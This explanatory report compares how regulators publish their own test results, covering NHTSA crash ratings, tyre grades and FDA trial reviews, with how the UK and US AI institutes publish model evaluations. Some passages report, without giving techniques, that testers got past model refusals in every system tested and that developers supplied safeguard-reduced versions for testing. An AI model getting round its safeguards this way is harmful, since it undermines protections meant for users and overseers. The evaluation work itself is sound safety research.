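# Regulators that publish their own test results, compared with frontier AI oversight

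## AI institutes, test results and the question of who publishes them

Some public bodies test products themselves and publish what they find under the product's name. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars into walls and measures what happens to the dummies inside. Government researchers then analyse the measurements, release them to the public and write national safety standards. The US government also runs a small centre that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the centre has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasted the two agencies in November.

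The contrast is valid, with some qualifications. The road safety agency can write binding rules for carmakers, while the AI centre has no such power over AI companies and tests their unreleased systems only when they agree. The centre also did not stop publishing all at once. Officials told it to stop in June 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but it released an assessment of a Chinese model that July.

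### Models, evaluations and system cards

A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change within months. The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and test it without asking. Other models, including most of the strongest, are closed, and outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service.

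An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes both kinds. To measure ability, the institute graded cybersecurity tasks by the experience a human would need to finish them. Models completed 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% about two years later. To study behaviour, the institute tried to get models to answer harmful requests that developers had trained them to refuse, and found a way past the refusals in every system it tested.

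Neither result measures harm. The institute itself warns that a model's compliance with a dangerous request does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could obtain it. Crash tests measure something closer to injury, because the force on a dummy's chest is a fairly direct indicator of broken ribs.

Developers also run evaluations and report them in a system card, which they usually publish with the model and which sometimes includes findings from outside testers. Most of what the public knows about the safety of closed frontier models comes from these cards.

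### The British and American institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts such bodies in ten countries besides the United Kingdom, including France and Japan. Most of these institutes lack regulatory powers.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On its home page, it describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It had evaluated more than 30 models by the time of its first trends report, in which it says it had until then "primarily shared" the results within government and with AI companies. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the new prime minister, Andy Burnham,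 dissolved the department in July 2026. Responsibility for AI then went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Institute for Government.

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that, under the Trump administration, the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Lutnick complained at the time that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

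In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). According to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not indicate a new field of research. Some experts call the phrase more aspirational than accurate.

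The centre has been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under each of its names. NIST is the federal measurement agency, and it also publishes rankings of face recognition software by product name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models.

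### Four kinds of evidence

"The government checked it" can describe very different events, and it helps to separate four kinds of evidence that news reports often run together.

An agency carries out its own test when it designs or chooses the procedure, runs it or commissions a laboratory to run it, and reports the outcome under its own name. Crash tests meet this definition, as does the study in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the July release mentioned above. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so CAISI could examine it without anyone's permission. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US comparison models.

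Re-analysis starts from data that the maker collected, and drug regulators mostly work this way. The company runs the clinical trial and submits the results, which the agency's own reviewers then analyze again. The reviewers can catch a bad calculation or reject the company's interpretation of a side effect, but they cannot recover a measurement that the company never took.

A disclosure rule requires the maker to measure its own product and publish the findings. Food ingredient lists are one example. The government sets the format and can punish false entries, but officials do not have to test the food themselves. A system card can look much like the result of such a rule, although developers were publishing system cards before any law required them.

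Private tests have no official standing, but they can be fast. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published scores for GLM-5.2 the day after the model came out. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives it 51 on the company's general index, seven points above the next open-weight models. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, too late for a buyer choosing a model in June. The company's headline results covered ability and cost, while CAISI also tested what the model would refuse to do, which a government should care about even if a paying customer may not care much.

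These approaches are worth keeping apart because they fail in different ways. A regulator's own test can use a poor procedure or an unrepresentative specimen. Re-analysis inherits any gaps in the maker's data. A disclosure rule depends on the maker's honesty and on someone's willingness to prosecute, and a private tester may have customers to please. When a product goes through more than one of these, or two agencies examine it, the results can at least be compared. UK AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2. UK AISI put it four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, and CAISI matched its cyber ability to that of a closed model released four months earlier. The two findings are reasonably consistent, which readers can see because both institutes published.

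### A government finding inside a company's document

The distinction gets harder to apply when a company publishes the results of tests run by a public body. Suppose an AI institute does pre-deployment testing, examining a closed model before its release. Its staff find a way around the safeguards and tell the developer. The developer fixes part of the weakness and describes the episode in two paragraphs of its system card, but the institute publishes nothing.

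This evidence is best described as a government test that the maker disclosed voluntarily. The institute, a public body, gathered the data with its own staff and method, so the evidence is not a re-analysis. It does not fully count as the institute's own test, because the institute did not report it. If no law required the two paragraphs, they were not published under a disclosure rule.

This distinction affects what a reader can conclude from the two paragraphs. The developer chose which findings to mention and how much context to give them, and the institute may or may not have seen and corrected the wording beforehand. A second developer whose model did worse in the same test could leave the result out, and readers could not tell whether its model had been tested at all. The arrangement still has some merit, since the public learns of the finding on the day of release, and a company that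 publishes an unflattering result from a government laboratory gives up some advantage. But readers have no assurance that a worse result would also have been published.

UK AISI's trends report has the opposite gap. The institute published it under its own name but pooled most of the results and left out product names. In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, breaking the newer system's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort for requests about biological misuse. The report calls the newer system "Model B". The public could therefore learn that strong safeguards are possible, but a hospital or ministry choosing between the two systems could not use the result to decide which to buy.

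### Four questions to ask of a testing programme

Cases like these can be classified by how the tester gets the product, who sets the method, who decides whether to publish the results, and who pays.

A tester needs access to a product before it has any results to publish. An agency that buys a car from a dealer or downloads an open-weight model gets what any customer gets, and the maker has no chance to prepare a special version. To test a closed model before its release, an institute has to ask the developer. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which customers can't buy. These versions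 let testers see what a model can do once someone has defeated its refusals. Cooperation therefore lets an institute test more than it could by buying the product, but its access depends on the developer's goodwill, and other governments can interfere with that. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

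Control of the method matters because whoever writes the test decides what counts as a good result. UK AISI measures knowledge of biology and chemistry with question sets that it developed privately. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent developers from training models on them, but it also means outsiders cannot rerun the test. With a public procedure, anyone can check the work, but makers can design their products for the test.

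The main question about publication is whether the law requires an agency to release its results or only permits it to. Even a duty to publish normally has exceptions, above all for business information that the law allows or requires the agency to withhold as commercially confidential. The US centre has had something weaker than a duty. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate". The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quoted that phrase in an August letter to the Commerce Department, complaining that publication had reportedly ceased (Khanna, 2026). None of the six tasks that NIST now lists for the centre commits it to releasing results. Without a duty to publish, an agency has to justify each release to whoever supervises it that year, rather than having to justify only what it withholds.

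Who pays for testing affects both the tester's independence and how much it can test. Makers who pay usually gain some say over how the testing is done. Public funding removes that problem but leaves the tester exposed to the legislature or minister who grants it. A public budget also limits how many products the agency can test and how soon it can retest them after a change. This is a serious limit for AI models, because a developer can update a closed model at any time.

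### Why later rules depend on public results

Governments are still deciding what to require of frontier AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), for instance, promises to look at how serious AI incidents and near misses might be identified and reported, and quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government will "legislate wherever necessary". Anyone drafting such a law will want to know what current models score on the relevant tests, how much scores vary between laboratories, and whether companies could meet a given limit.

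Ministers can learn the results in private, and UK AISI's habit of reporting within government relies on this. But a legislator outside the government, a court hearing a company's challenge or a rival firm told to meet the same standard would have to take the results on trust. UK AISI gave a broader reason for publishing when it issued its trends report, saying that the public needs "accessible, data-driven insights" to cope with the pace of change. The Republican senator Ted Budd gave a commercial reason in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because its research helps the companies that build models and the people who design tests for them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

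Published results also outlast the offices that produce them. Since 2023 the US centre has changed its name twice and lost directors, and the British institute's parent department has ceased to exist. A table of scores that gives the product name, date and method is still usable after such changes, but a briefing to a minister may not be once that minister has left office.

Only some of the bodies in this comparison are regulators in the strict sense. The road safety agency and the agencies that license medicines can make rules or keep a product off the market. NIST, UK AISI and CAISI can do neither, and CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. When a body without these powers publishes a bad result, any consequence has to come from someone else who reads it, such as a buyer, a legislator or an agency that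 does have them.

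## Crash tests on cars the agency buys itself

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can write standards and force recalls, but its star ratings come from a separate programme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which only informs buyers. A car with one star is legal to sell in the United States. Claims Journal (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that carmakers covet five stars because many buyers consider the ratings. NHTSA has therefore run its best-known tests for 47 years without using its regulatory powers, which makes NCAP more like the AI institutes than it first appears.

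### Five miles an hour above the standard

The programme goes back to 1972, when Congress, in Title II of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act, told the Transportation Department to give car buyers information on several subjects, including crashworthiness, or how well a car protects the people inside it from injury or death in an accident. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), the agency set up the programme in 1978 and began frontal crash tests a year later.

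Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, described how the tests began in a 2019 speech published online by NRSPP, an Australian road safety partnership. She wanted cars to do better than the federal frontal crash test required, which ran at 30 mph. But the airbag rule containing that test had come out only in July 1977, after ten years of controversy, and she saw no political chance of raising the speed. Jim Hackney, an agency engineer, and his boss Ken Digges suggested that NHTSA instead crash cars at 35 mph, a speed at which no law required them to pass, and tell the public the results.

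A car has about 36% more crash energy to absorb at 35 mph than at 30, because the energy rises with the square of speed. In spring 1978, the president of General Motors, Pete Estes, told Claybrook that his company checked its cars against the 30 mph standard at only 31 mph. She had assumed 34 or 35, because cars vary in production and a maker needs some margin to be sure that every one complies.

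The new tests had no budget, so Claybrook took money from enforcement of the existing standards and used the same crash for both the new tests and enforcement. A car that stayed within the injury limits at 35 mph had also met the standard at 30 mph, so only a car that failed at 35 needed a second crash at 30.

Sources differ slightly on when the first results came out. *Part 1 Early Years 1979 1986* (2012), a hobbyist's history, puts the first official crash on 21 May 1979 and the first release of results on 15 October. Claybrook remembered a press conference in early spring of that year about 1978 models. She may have misremembered by a few months, or she may have been describing earlier trial crashes. The first scoring system was pass or fail. A car passed if both front dummies stayed below 1,000 on the Head Injury Criterion, a number calculated from how violently the head decelerates,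 and below 60 times the force of gravity at the chest. NHTSA tested 25 vehicles in 1979, and the average score for the driver's head was 1,223, which was over the limit.

At a conference in Paris in 1978, Claybrook warned the Japanese companies that their small cars did badly in crash tests at 35 mph and that NHTSA would publish the results by make and model. These cars were selling fast in the United States because they used little fuel. The Japanese companies came to her press conference with statements about the improvements they were making. The American companies, whose cars did better, fought the programme. Jack Gillis, who worked at NHTSA then, wrote in the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA’s New Car Assessment Program* (2019) that the American companies spent millions trying to kill the only competitive edge they had over their Japanese rivals.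 He guessed that the Japanese companies spent less than that on fixing their cars.

Gillis, who had a marketing degree, also turned the engineers' data into something people would read. *The Car Book* (1980) was a 68-page booklet that listed the crash results by make and model. Claybrook offered it free on Phil Donahue's national television show, and 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. Leaders of the American car industry went to see her boss, the Secretary of Transportation, who called her in to explain herself. She told him that NHTSA already routinely made crash data public and that the booklet only made the data easy to understand, which is presumably why the companies objected to it.

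### What the agency must do and what it may do

The 1972 provisions are now in chapter 323 of title 49, which the U.S. Code's *Consumer Information* (2021) sets out in full. The Secretary of Transportation, who acts through NHTSA, "shall maintain a program" for developing information on crashworthiness and crash avoidance, and "shall provide to the public" that information. It must be in a "simple and understandable form" that allows comparison "among the makes and models" of cars. An agency could not meet the comparison requirement with pooled, anonymous results like most of those in the UK AI Security Institute's trends report.

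Other powers in the chapter are optional. The Secretary "may require passenger motor vehicle dealers to distribute the information", and may inspect company records, order written answers and summon witnesses. A company that refuses to supply information faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations, which is a small sum for a large carmaker.

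In the provisions on crashworthiness information, Congress set no crash speed, minimum number of cars or timetable for new tests, so a Secretary could meet the duty with a minimal programme. A confidentiality clause keeps trade secrets obtained through the Secretary's investigative powers inside the government, though committees of Congress can see them. The clause has little bearing on crash tests because NHTSA tests cars it owns and takes the measurements with its own instruments, not from the maker's files.

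In 2005 Congress required the window price sticker on every new car to show the ratings. Claybrook credits the Republican senator Mike DeWine, who added the clause at the request of consumer groups, and she values the requirement because dealers rarely volunteer the information. If NHTSA has not rated a car, the sticker must disclose that too. In 2021 Congress gave NHTSA one year to finish updates to the ratings that the agency had proposed in December 2015, but the agency took three years.

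### From the dealer's lot to five stars

NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers and does not accept them from manufacturers, so manufacturers have as little say in whether a test happens as the developer of a downloadable AI model. To keep this independence, the agency has to pay for the cars and wait until they are on sale, when the first customers may already be driving them.

For its frontal crash test, NHTSA buys a car, and staff at a test laboratory belt a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman into the front passenger seat. They then run the car into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, which NHTSA compares to a head-on collision between two similar cars, each travelling at 35 mph. Instruments record the forces on each dummy's head, neck, chest, pelvis, legs and feet.

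These readings become stars by way of a formula that NHTSA adopted in 2008 and has used since model year 2011. For each part of the body, a curve fitted to injury data converts the reading into a probability of serious injury, roughly one that would put a person in hospital. The curve for the male dummy's chest is

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(10.5456 − 1.568 × D^0.4612))

where D is the number of millimetres by which the crash compresses the chest. The head, neck and thigh have curves of their own. NHTSA then combines the four probabilities as if the injuries were independent of one another:

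P(any serious injury) = 1 − (1 − P(head)) × (1 − P(neck)) × (1 − P(chest)) × (1 − P(thigh))

With invented but plausible readings for the driver of the saloon, the sum looks like this:

| Part of the body | Reading | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head Injury Criterion of 300 | 0.9% |
| Neck | 0.25 on an index of force and bending | 6.1% |
| Chest | 22 mm of compression | 1.8% |
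| Thigh | 2 kilonewtons of force | 0.9% |
| Combined | | 9.4% |

A driver's risk below 10% earns five stars, so this car gets five. A risk of 10% to 15% earns four stars, 15% to 20% earns three, 20% to 40% earns two, and anything higher earns one. If the seat belt had compressed the chest by 30 mm instead of 22, the chest figure would have risen to 4.7% and the combined risk to 12%, dropping the driver's rating to four stars.

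The neck accounts for most of the risk in this example, partly because of the curve itself. Even a neck index of zero gives a probability of 3.8%, so every car starts with more than a third of the maximum risk allowed for five stars. The percentages are better for ranking cars than for predicting what will happen to a particular driver.

NHTSA makes the same calculation for the passenger, using curves for a smaller body, and averages the two results to get the frontal rating. Frontal ratings are comparable only between cars within 250 pounds of each other, because the barrier test represents a crash with a vehicle of the same weight. A small car with five stars may still protect its occupants poorly in a crash with a heavy three-star pickup.

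The side ratings do not have this limit, because every car undergoes the same impact. In one side test, a 3,000-pound barrier with a soft front hits the stationary car at 38.5 mph. In the other, the car slides into a pole 25 cm wide at 20 mph. NHTSA measures force on the lower spine in both tests but leaves it out of the star ratings, and reports very high readings separately. The overall score gives the frontal crash a weight of five twelfths, the side crashes four twelfths and rollover risk three twelfths. NHTSA publishes its test procedures, the crash report for each model and a dataset of the ratings, so readers can trace a rating to the crash that produced it.

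NHTSA's ratings page for a car shows checkmarks for driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, alongside the crash-test stars. The agency awards many of these checkmarks because the maker has attested that the car passes. It does test some of the systems and publish the reports, but a checkmark that depends on an attestation is closer to a company's disclosure than to an agency's own test.

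The programme has been cheap, receiving about $10 million a year in President Obama's second term and $8 million in 2020, when it had eight full-time staff. A full set of ratings takes more than one car per model, because the frontal crash wrecks the front and both side crashes hit the driver's side. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency as a whole shrank from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 by January 2026, and that Congress appropriated $23 million less for the year than the reduced sum the Trump administration had requested.

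### Why publication has been hard to stop

Presidents have interfered with crash testing twice, with different results. NHTSA's first administrator, William Haddon, ran some crash tests shortly before President Nixon dismissed him in February 1969, and by Claybrook's account the Nixon White House then prohibited new ones. Twelve years later, the Reagan administration inherited *The Car Book* and faced a furious car industry, which persuaded it to cancel the booklet, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2015). The tests continued because, Claybrook says, her successor was afraid to stop something so popular.

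Popularity surely helped, but so did the 1972 law, which did not exist when Nixon's staff shut down the earlier tests. It also mattered that the results were already public. Gillis left the government and kept publishing *The Car Book* with the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit group, using NHTSA's data, so cancelling the official booklet achieved rather little.

Carmakers' interests changed as well. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1994), a condensed version of a report that NHTSA sent to Congress, describes an 18-month study in which consumers and journalists asked for simpler results that they could compare. NHTSA introduced star ratings in the 1990s, and carmakers began putting them in advertisements, though Claybrook notes that they usually did so only when the ratings were flattering. A company that has spent money advertising five stars has a reason to want the programme to continue,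 but less reason to want the test to get harder.

A dispute over tyre grades led a court to rule on a duty to publish. In 1966 Congress ordered a uniform grading system for tyres within two years. Treadwear grades, which indicate how long the tread will last, took effect only in 1979, after a consumer lawsuit against NHTSA and two rounds of litigation by tyre makers. In 1983 NHTSA suspended them indefinitely. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Center for Auto Safety sued. In *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), Judge Mikva held for the federal appeals court in Washington that the suspension was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision an agency has not properly justified.

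Tyre makers tested their own products and assigned these grades themselves, as NHTSA (1995) confirmed a decade later. The agency supplied the test method and did some checking. Each tyre ran 6,400 miles in a convoy over a course at San Angelo, Texas, and testers measured the tread every 800 miles. One car in the convoy carried monitoring tyres to detect changes in the road and the weather. A maker could assign a lower grade than the test result supported, because the grade was a promise of minimum performance.

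NHTSA had found defects in this scheme. Similar tyres could differ by as much as 80 points when retested, on a scale where results generally ranged from 100 to 300. Makers also lowered their tyres' grades by different amounts, so a better tyre could carry a worse grade. The agency argued that the government had a "superior duty" not to take part in a system that might mislead people.

Mikva compared NHTSA's reasoning to a manual "for the compulsive perfectionist". He pointed out that tyre makers had shown the agency variation of up to 110 points years earlier, and it had still defended the test in court. NHTSA had also conceded that three main sources of error, including faulty scales and tread gauges, looked easy to correct, but had not explained why it could not keep the grades while correcting them. It brought the grades back in December 1984.

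The ruling helps protect any published test, because every test has flaws that an agency could use as a reason to stop publishing. It offers much less protection against delay. Tyre buyers waited 13 years for grades that Congress had wanted in two, then lost them for almost two more while the case went on. The star ratings rest on a different statute, chapter 323, but it uses the same "shall", and an administrator who tried to drop the ratings would have to expect a similar lawsuit.

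### Crash tests without a regulator

Euro NCAP has no legal power over carmakers. It is a non-profit association whose members include several European transport ministries, motoring clubs and consumer groups, and carmakers cannot join. Members pay for tests of models they choose, and a maker can also pay to have its own model tested. In either case, Euro NCAP selects the individual car, and if the model is already on sale, it buys one anonymously from a dealer. This is a sensible compromise because makers can help fund the tests without choosing the individual car.

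When its first results came out in 1997, carmakers attacked the tests, much as those in Detroit had attacked NHTSA's. They complained that the criteria were too severe for any car ever to earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did so that July.

The European programme has since overtaken the American one. It was rating protection for pedestrians and cyclists, and automatic braking at night, while NHTSA was still working through comments on its 2015 proposals. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's long-serving secretary general, says this is largely because Euro NCAP is not a government programme and can work out new tests directly with carmakers and suppliers. Claybrook agrees that the US programme has fallen "shamefully behind", but she still wants a public one, in which taxpayers fund the tests and anyone can comment on the methods before the agency adopts them. The notice-and-comment process slows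 NHTSA, but it also gives outsiders a formal say in the tests and leaves a written record of what the carmakers asked for.

In the United States, car insurers fund a rival set of ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Insurers pay for injuries, so they gain when cars protect people better. The institute chooses the models and generally buys them from dealers, although for some ratings it accepts a maker's own crash data and checks a sample. Claybrook thinks the institute's ratings are often more stringent than the government's.

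In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test that neither NHTSA nor the law required. A car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front end on the driver's side, as if it had clipped a tree or a pole. The impact misses the main structures that absorb energy in a full frontal crash. Only three of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, were rated acceptable or better. Mercedes-Benz, whose C-Class was rated poor, replied that such accidents were unusually severe and uncommon. Carmakers raised similar objections to all three programmes, whether or not the tester had legal powers, and in each case many then changed their cars.

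### When nearly every car gets top marks

Gillis calls the main problem with NHTSA's ratings "starflation". Most vehicles now get virtually the same number of stars, so buyers can no longer tell good cars from bad ones. In *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, the National Consumers League calls the rating "a mere participation trophy", with nearly all manufacturers earning four or five stars.

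Some of this crowding reflects success, since the average car of 1979 failed the driver's head test and modern cars pass. But the bands are too wide to reward further progress. Cars with a 6% and a 9% risk of serious injury both get five stars, although the second risk is 50% higher. *The Car Book* avoids this problem by regrading NHTSA's data on a scale of one to ten, which Gillis can do only because the agency publishes the measurements as well as the stars. He also wants NHTSA to raise the test speed, or to let carmakers advertise the highest speed at which each car would pass.

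Critics also object to the single test speed. Impacts in the range of the 35 mph test caused only about 9% of severe injuries to belted occupants in US crash data from 1994 to 2015. A maker that tunes its seat belts and airbags for that crash may do little for people in slower ones, where most severe injuries happen. A standard test needs a fixed speed to give comparable results, so the answer is probably to add more kinds of test, which NHTSA has been slow to do.

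NHTSA says its last major upgrade took effect with model year 2011. In late 2024 it adopted the changes Congress had ordered in 2021, including its first rating for how well a car protects pedestrians it hits, and planned to introduce them with model year 2026. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked for a delay of at least a year, saying that companies could not check their cars against the pedestrian tests because the agency had not published the procedures. NHTSA agreed and in September 2025 postponed the changes to model year 2027.

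The makers' complaint was fair, since the agency had failed to publish the method. NHTSA was less receptive to their argument that the new pass-or-fail marks would give buyers too little information. It agreed that graded ratings would have some benefit but replied that checkmarks had worked before. The share of vehicles meeting its criteria for forward collision warning rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. The technology was spreading anyway, so the checkmarks can explain only part of the increase.

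The first pedestrian results came out on 18 September 2026, nearly 11 years after the 2015 proposals. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria. The ratings pages list each car's result as pass, fail, pending or "not submitted". Makers supply much of this evidence, so a result can be missing because the maker didn't submit it, which couldn't happen if NHTSA had bought and tested the car itself.

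More changes are under discussion, and some would come later than planned. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* had listed more advanced dummies and an angled frontal crash as possible updates through 2028. In May 2026 the agency proposed adding automatic brakes for reversing cars, then extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the carmakers' trade group. In August it proposed to revise the roadmap and drop two old tests, one of them a sharp steering manoeuvre that checks whether a car tips over. The agency's reason for dropping them was that they had achieved their goals, according to *USA*, a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) adds that the revised plan would delay a graded rating for crash-avoidance technology by one year, and new overall ratings and a new window sticker by two.

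IIHS can change its tests faster, but its small-overlap crash test shows how precisely makers can respond to a test. For the first few years IIHS hit only the driver's side. Many makers strengthened their cars, and their ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had its top rating for driver protection. Only the Hyundai Tucson protected the passenger well enough for a top rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor, and its structure crumpled 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

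Buying the cars anonymously could not have prevented this, because the RAV4s in the showroom had the same weakness as the one in the laboratory. The driver's rating was accurate, but it covered only the driver's side. Toyota had not cheated by strengthening the side that IIHS measured, but buyers could not know that the other side was different until someone crash-tested it. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and soon required a good result there for its highest award.

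## Drug regulators' published reviews of companies' trial data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely tests a new drug on patients itself and mostly re-analyses data from the company's own trials. It therefore relies on companies more than NHTSA does, since NHTSA can buy any car it wants to crash-test. But section 355 of the federal drug law, which govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prints in full, bars anyone from selling a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it, so a company that withholds its trial data cannot sell its drug there.

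The FDA leaves trials to companies mainly because of their cost. Companies ran 30 placebo-controlled trials with 13,747 patients for just four antidepressants that reached the market between 2008 and 2013, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). The agency approves an average of just under 56 novel drugs and biological products a year, according to American Action Forum's *Novel drug and biologic development impacts of recent FDA regulatory efforts*. Running the trials for all of them would cost the FDA many times its present budget.

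If a company's data leave a gap, the FDA can refuse approval until the company runs another trial. Under section 355, it can also order a trial after approval if it learns of a new safety problem. AI institutes have neither power, which is one reason some people have proposed an FDA-like body for AI.

### From the trial plan to the decision

The FDA gets involved years before a company applies for approval. Before giving an experimental drug to people in the United States, the company must send the agency a protocol, the written plan of the trial. The protocol sets out who may take part, how long treatment lasts and which measurement, the primary outcome, will be used to judge whether the drug worked. Companies usually discuss the design of their large late-stage trials with agency staff to avoid spending years on a trial that the FDA will find unconvincing.

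The FDA therefore has the trial plan before anyone knows the result. Turner and colleagues point out that a company then cannot hide the existence of a failed trial from the reviewers or replace its primary outcome with one that came out better. This step probably does the most to make the FDA's later publications reliable.

After the trials, the company submits its reports along with patient-level data, which list each participant's treatment, measurements, side effects and, for those who dropped out, the date they left. An FDA statistician can use these data to repeat the planned analysis from the beginning and check whether the result holds under other reasonable analytical choices, whereas a table of averages would let her check little more than the arithmetic.

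One such choice is how to handle dropouts. Suppose a patient leaves an eight-week depression trial in week three. One method uses the patient's last score as the week-eight score. Another uses a statistical model to estimate the later scores from the patient's own early ones and from the patients who stayed. Both methods are defensible, but they can give different answers, and a company that chose after seeing the results could pick the one that made its drug look better. The FDA judges the trial by the method the company named in advance.

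Inspectors also visit trial sites to compare the submitted data with the original records. The FDA's most public recent complaint about a company's data concerned deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In November 2026 the agency rejected it for the second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised the study's findings, according to Wu (2026), *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. Capricor disputes the agency's account, and its chief executive, Linda Marbán, says it will pursue every available path, according to Corbit (2026), *A Letter That Never Arrived*. Whichever side is right, the FDA would have had trouble questioning the data if it had received only summaries.

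The FDA can consult a panel of outside experts on difficult cases, normally at a public meeting. By law, each panel includes a consumer representative and someone from a drug manufacturer that the decision does not directly affect. In July 2026, a panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy deramiocel for the heart disease that Duchenne causes (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA does not have to follow a panel's advice, but everyone can see when it decides differently.

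Each discipline at FDA writes its own review, and the reviewers often disagree. Under FDA's *MAPP 6020.8* (2002), a staff manual, a scientific review was the reviewer's own work, and neither the reviewer nor a manager could alter it once it was final. A manager who disagreed with a major conclusion had to write a separate review or an addendum. Under *MAPP 6020.8 Rev. 1* (2016), staff then assemble these documents into an "action package" and circulate it to the review team and the official who will sign the decision.

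The rule on disagreements mattered in 2016, when the FDA approved eteplirsen, another Duchenne drug. The evidence came from a trial of 12 boys and from muscle samples in which the average level of dystrophin, the protein these patients lack, had risen from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal. The review team thought this increase was too small to show a benefit. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed to the commissioner, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA published the memos from the dispute along with the approval, so doctors could read the reviewers' own arguments against the drug.

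The process ends in either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", the FDA's term for a rejection that lists the application's problems. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* allows 180 days for this, but later agreements with industry set a target of ten months for a standard review of a novel drug, counted from when the agency accepts the application for review. If the FDA approves the drug, its disclosure staff go through the action package, black out trade secrets and personal details, and put the rest on the agency's website.

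### A deadline of 30 days

Outsiders used to get much of this material through requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The psychologist Irving Kirsch and his colleagues used the Act to obtain FDA data on 38 trials of six popular antidepressants, covering 6,944 patients. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that the drugs beat placebo by an average of less than two points on a standard depression scale, and that the response to placebo was 82% as large as the response to the drugs. Kirsch's work showed that the files held information doctors would want, but researchers had to know what to request and then wait for it.

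In 2007 Congress required the FDA to publish, by set deadlines, records it had previously disclosed on request. Under section 355(l)(2), the FDA must publish the action package for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. For other drugs, such as a new version of an old medicine, the 30 days start when the agency receives a third freedom-of-information request for the package. The FDA must also publish a summary review within 48 hours of approval, unless the review needs redaction.

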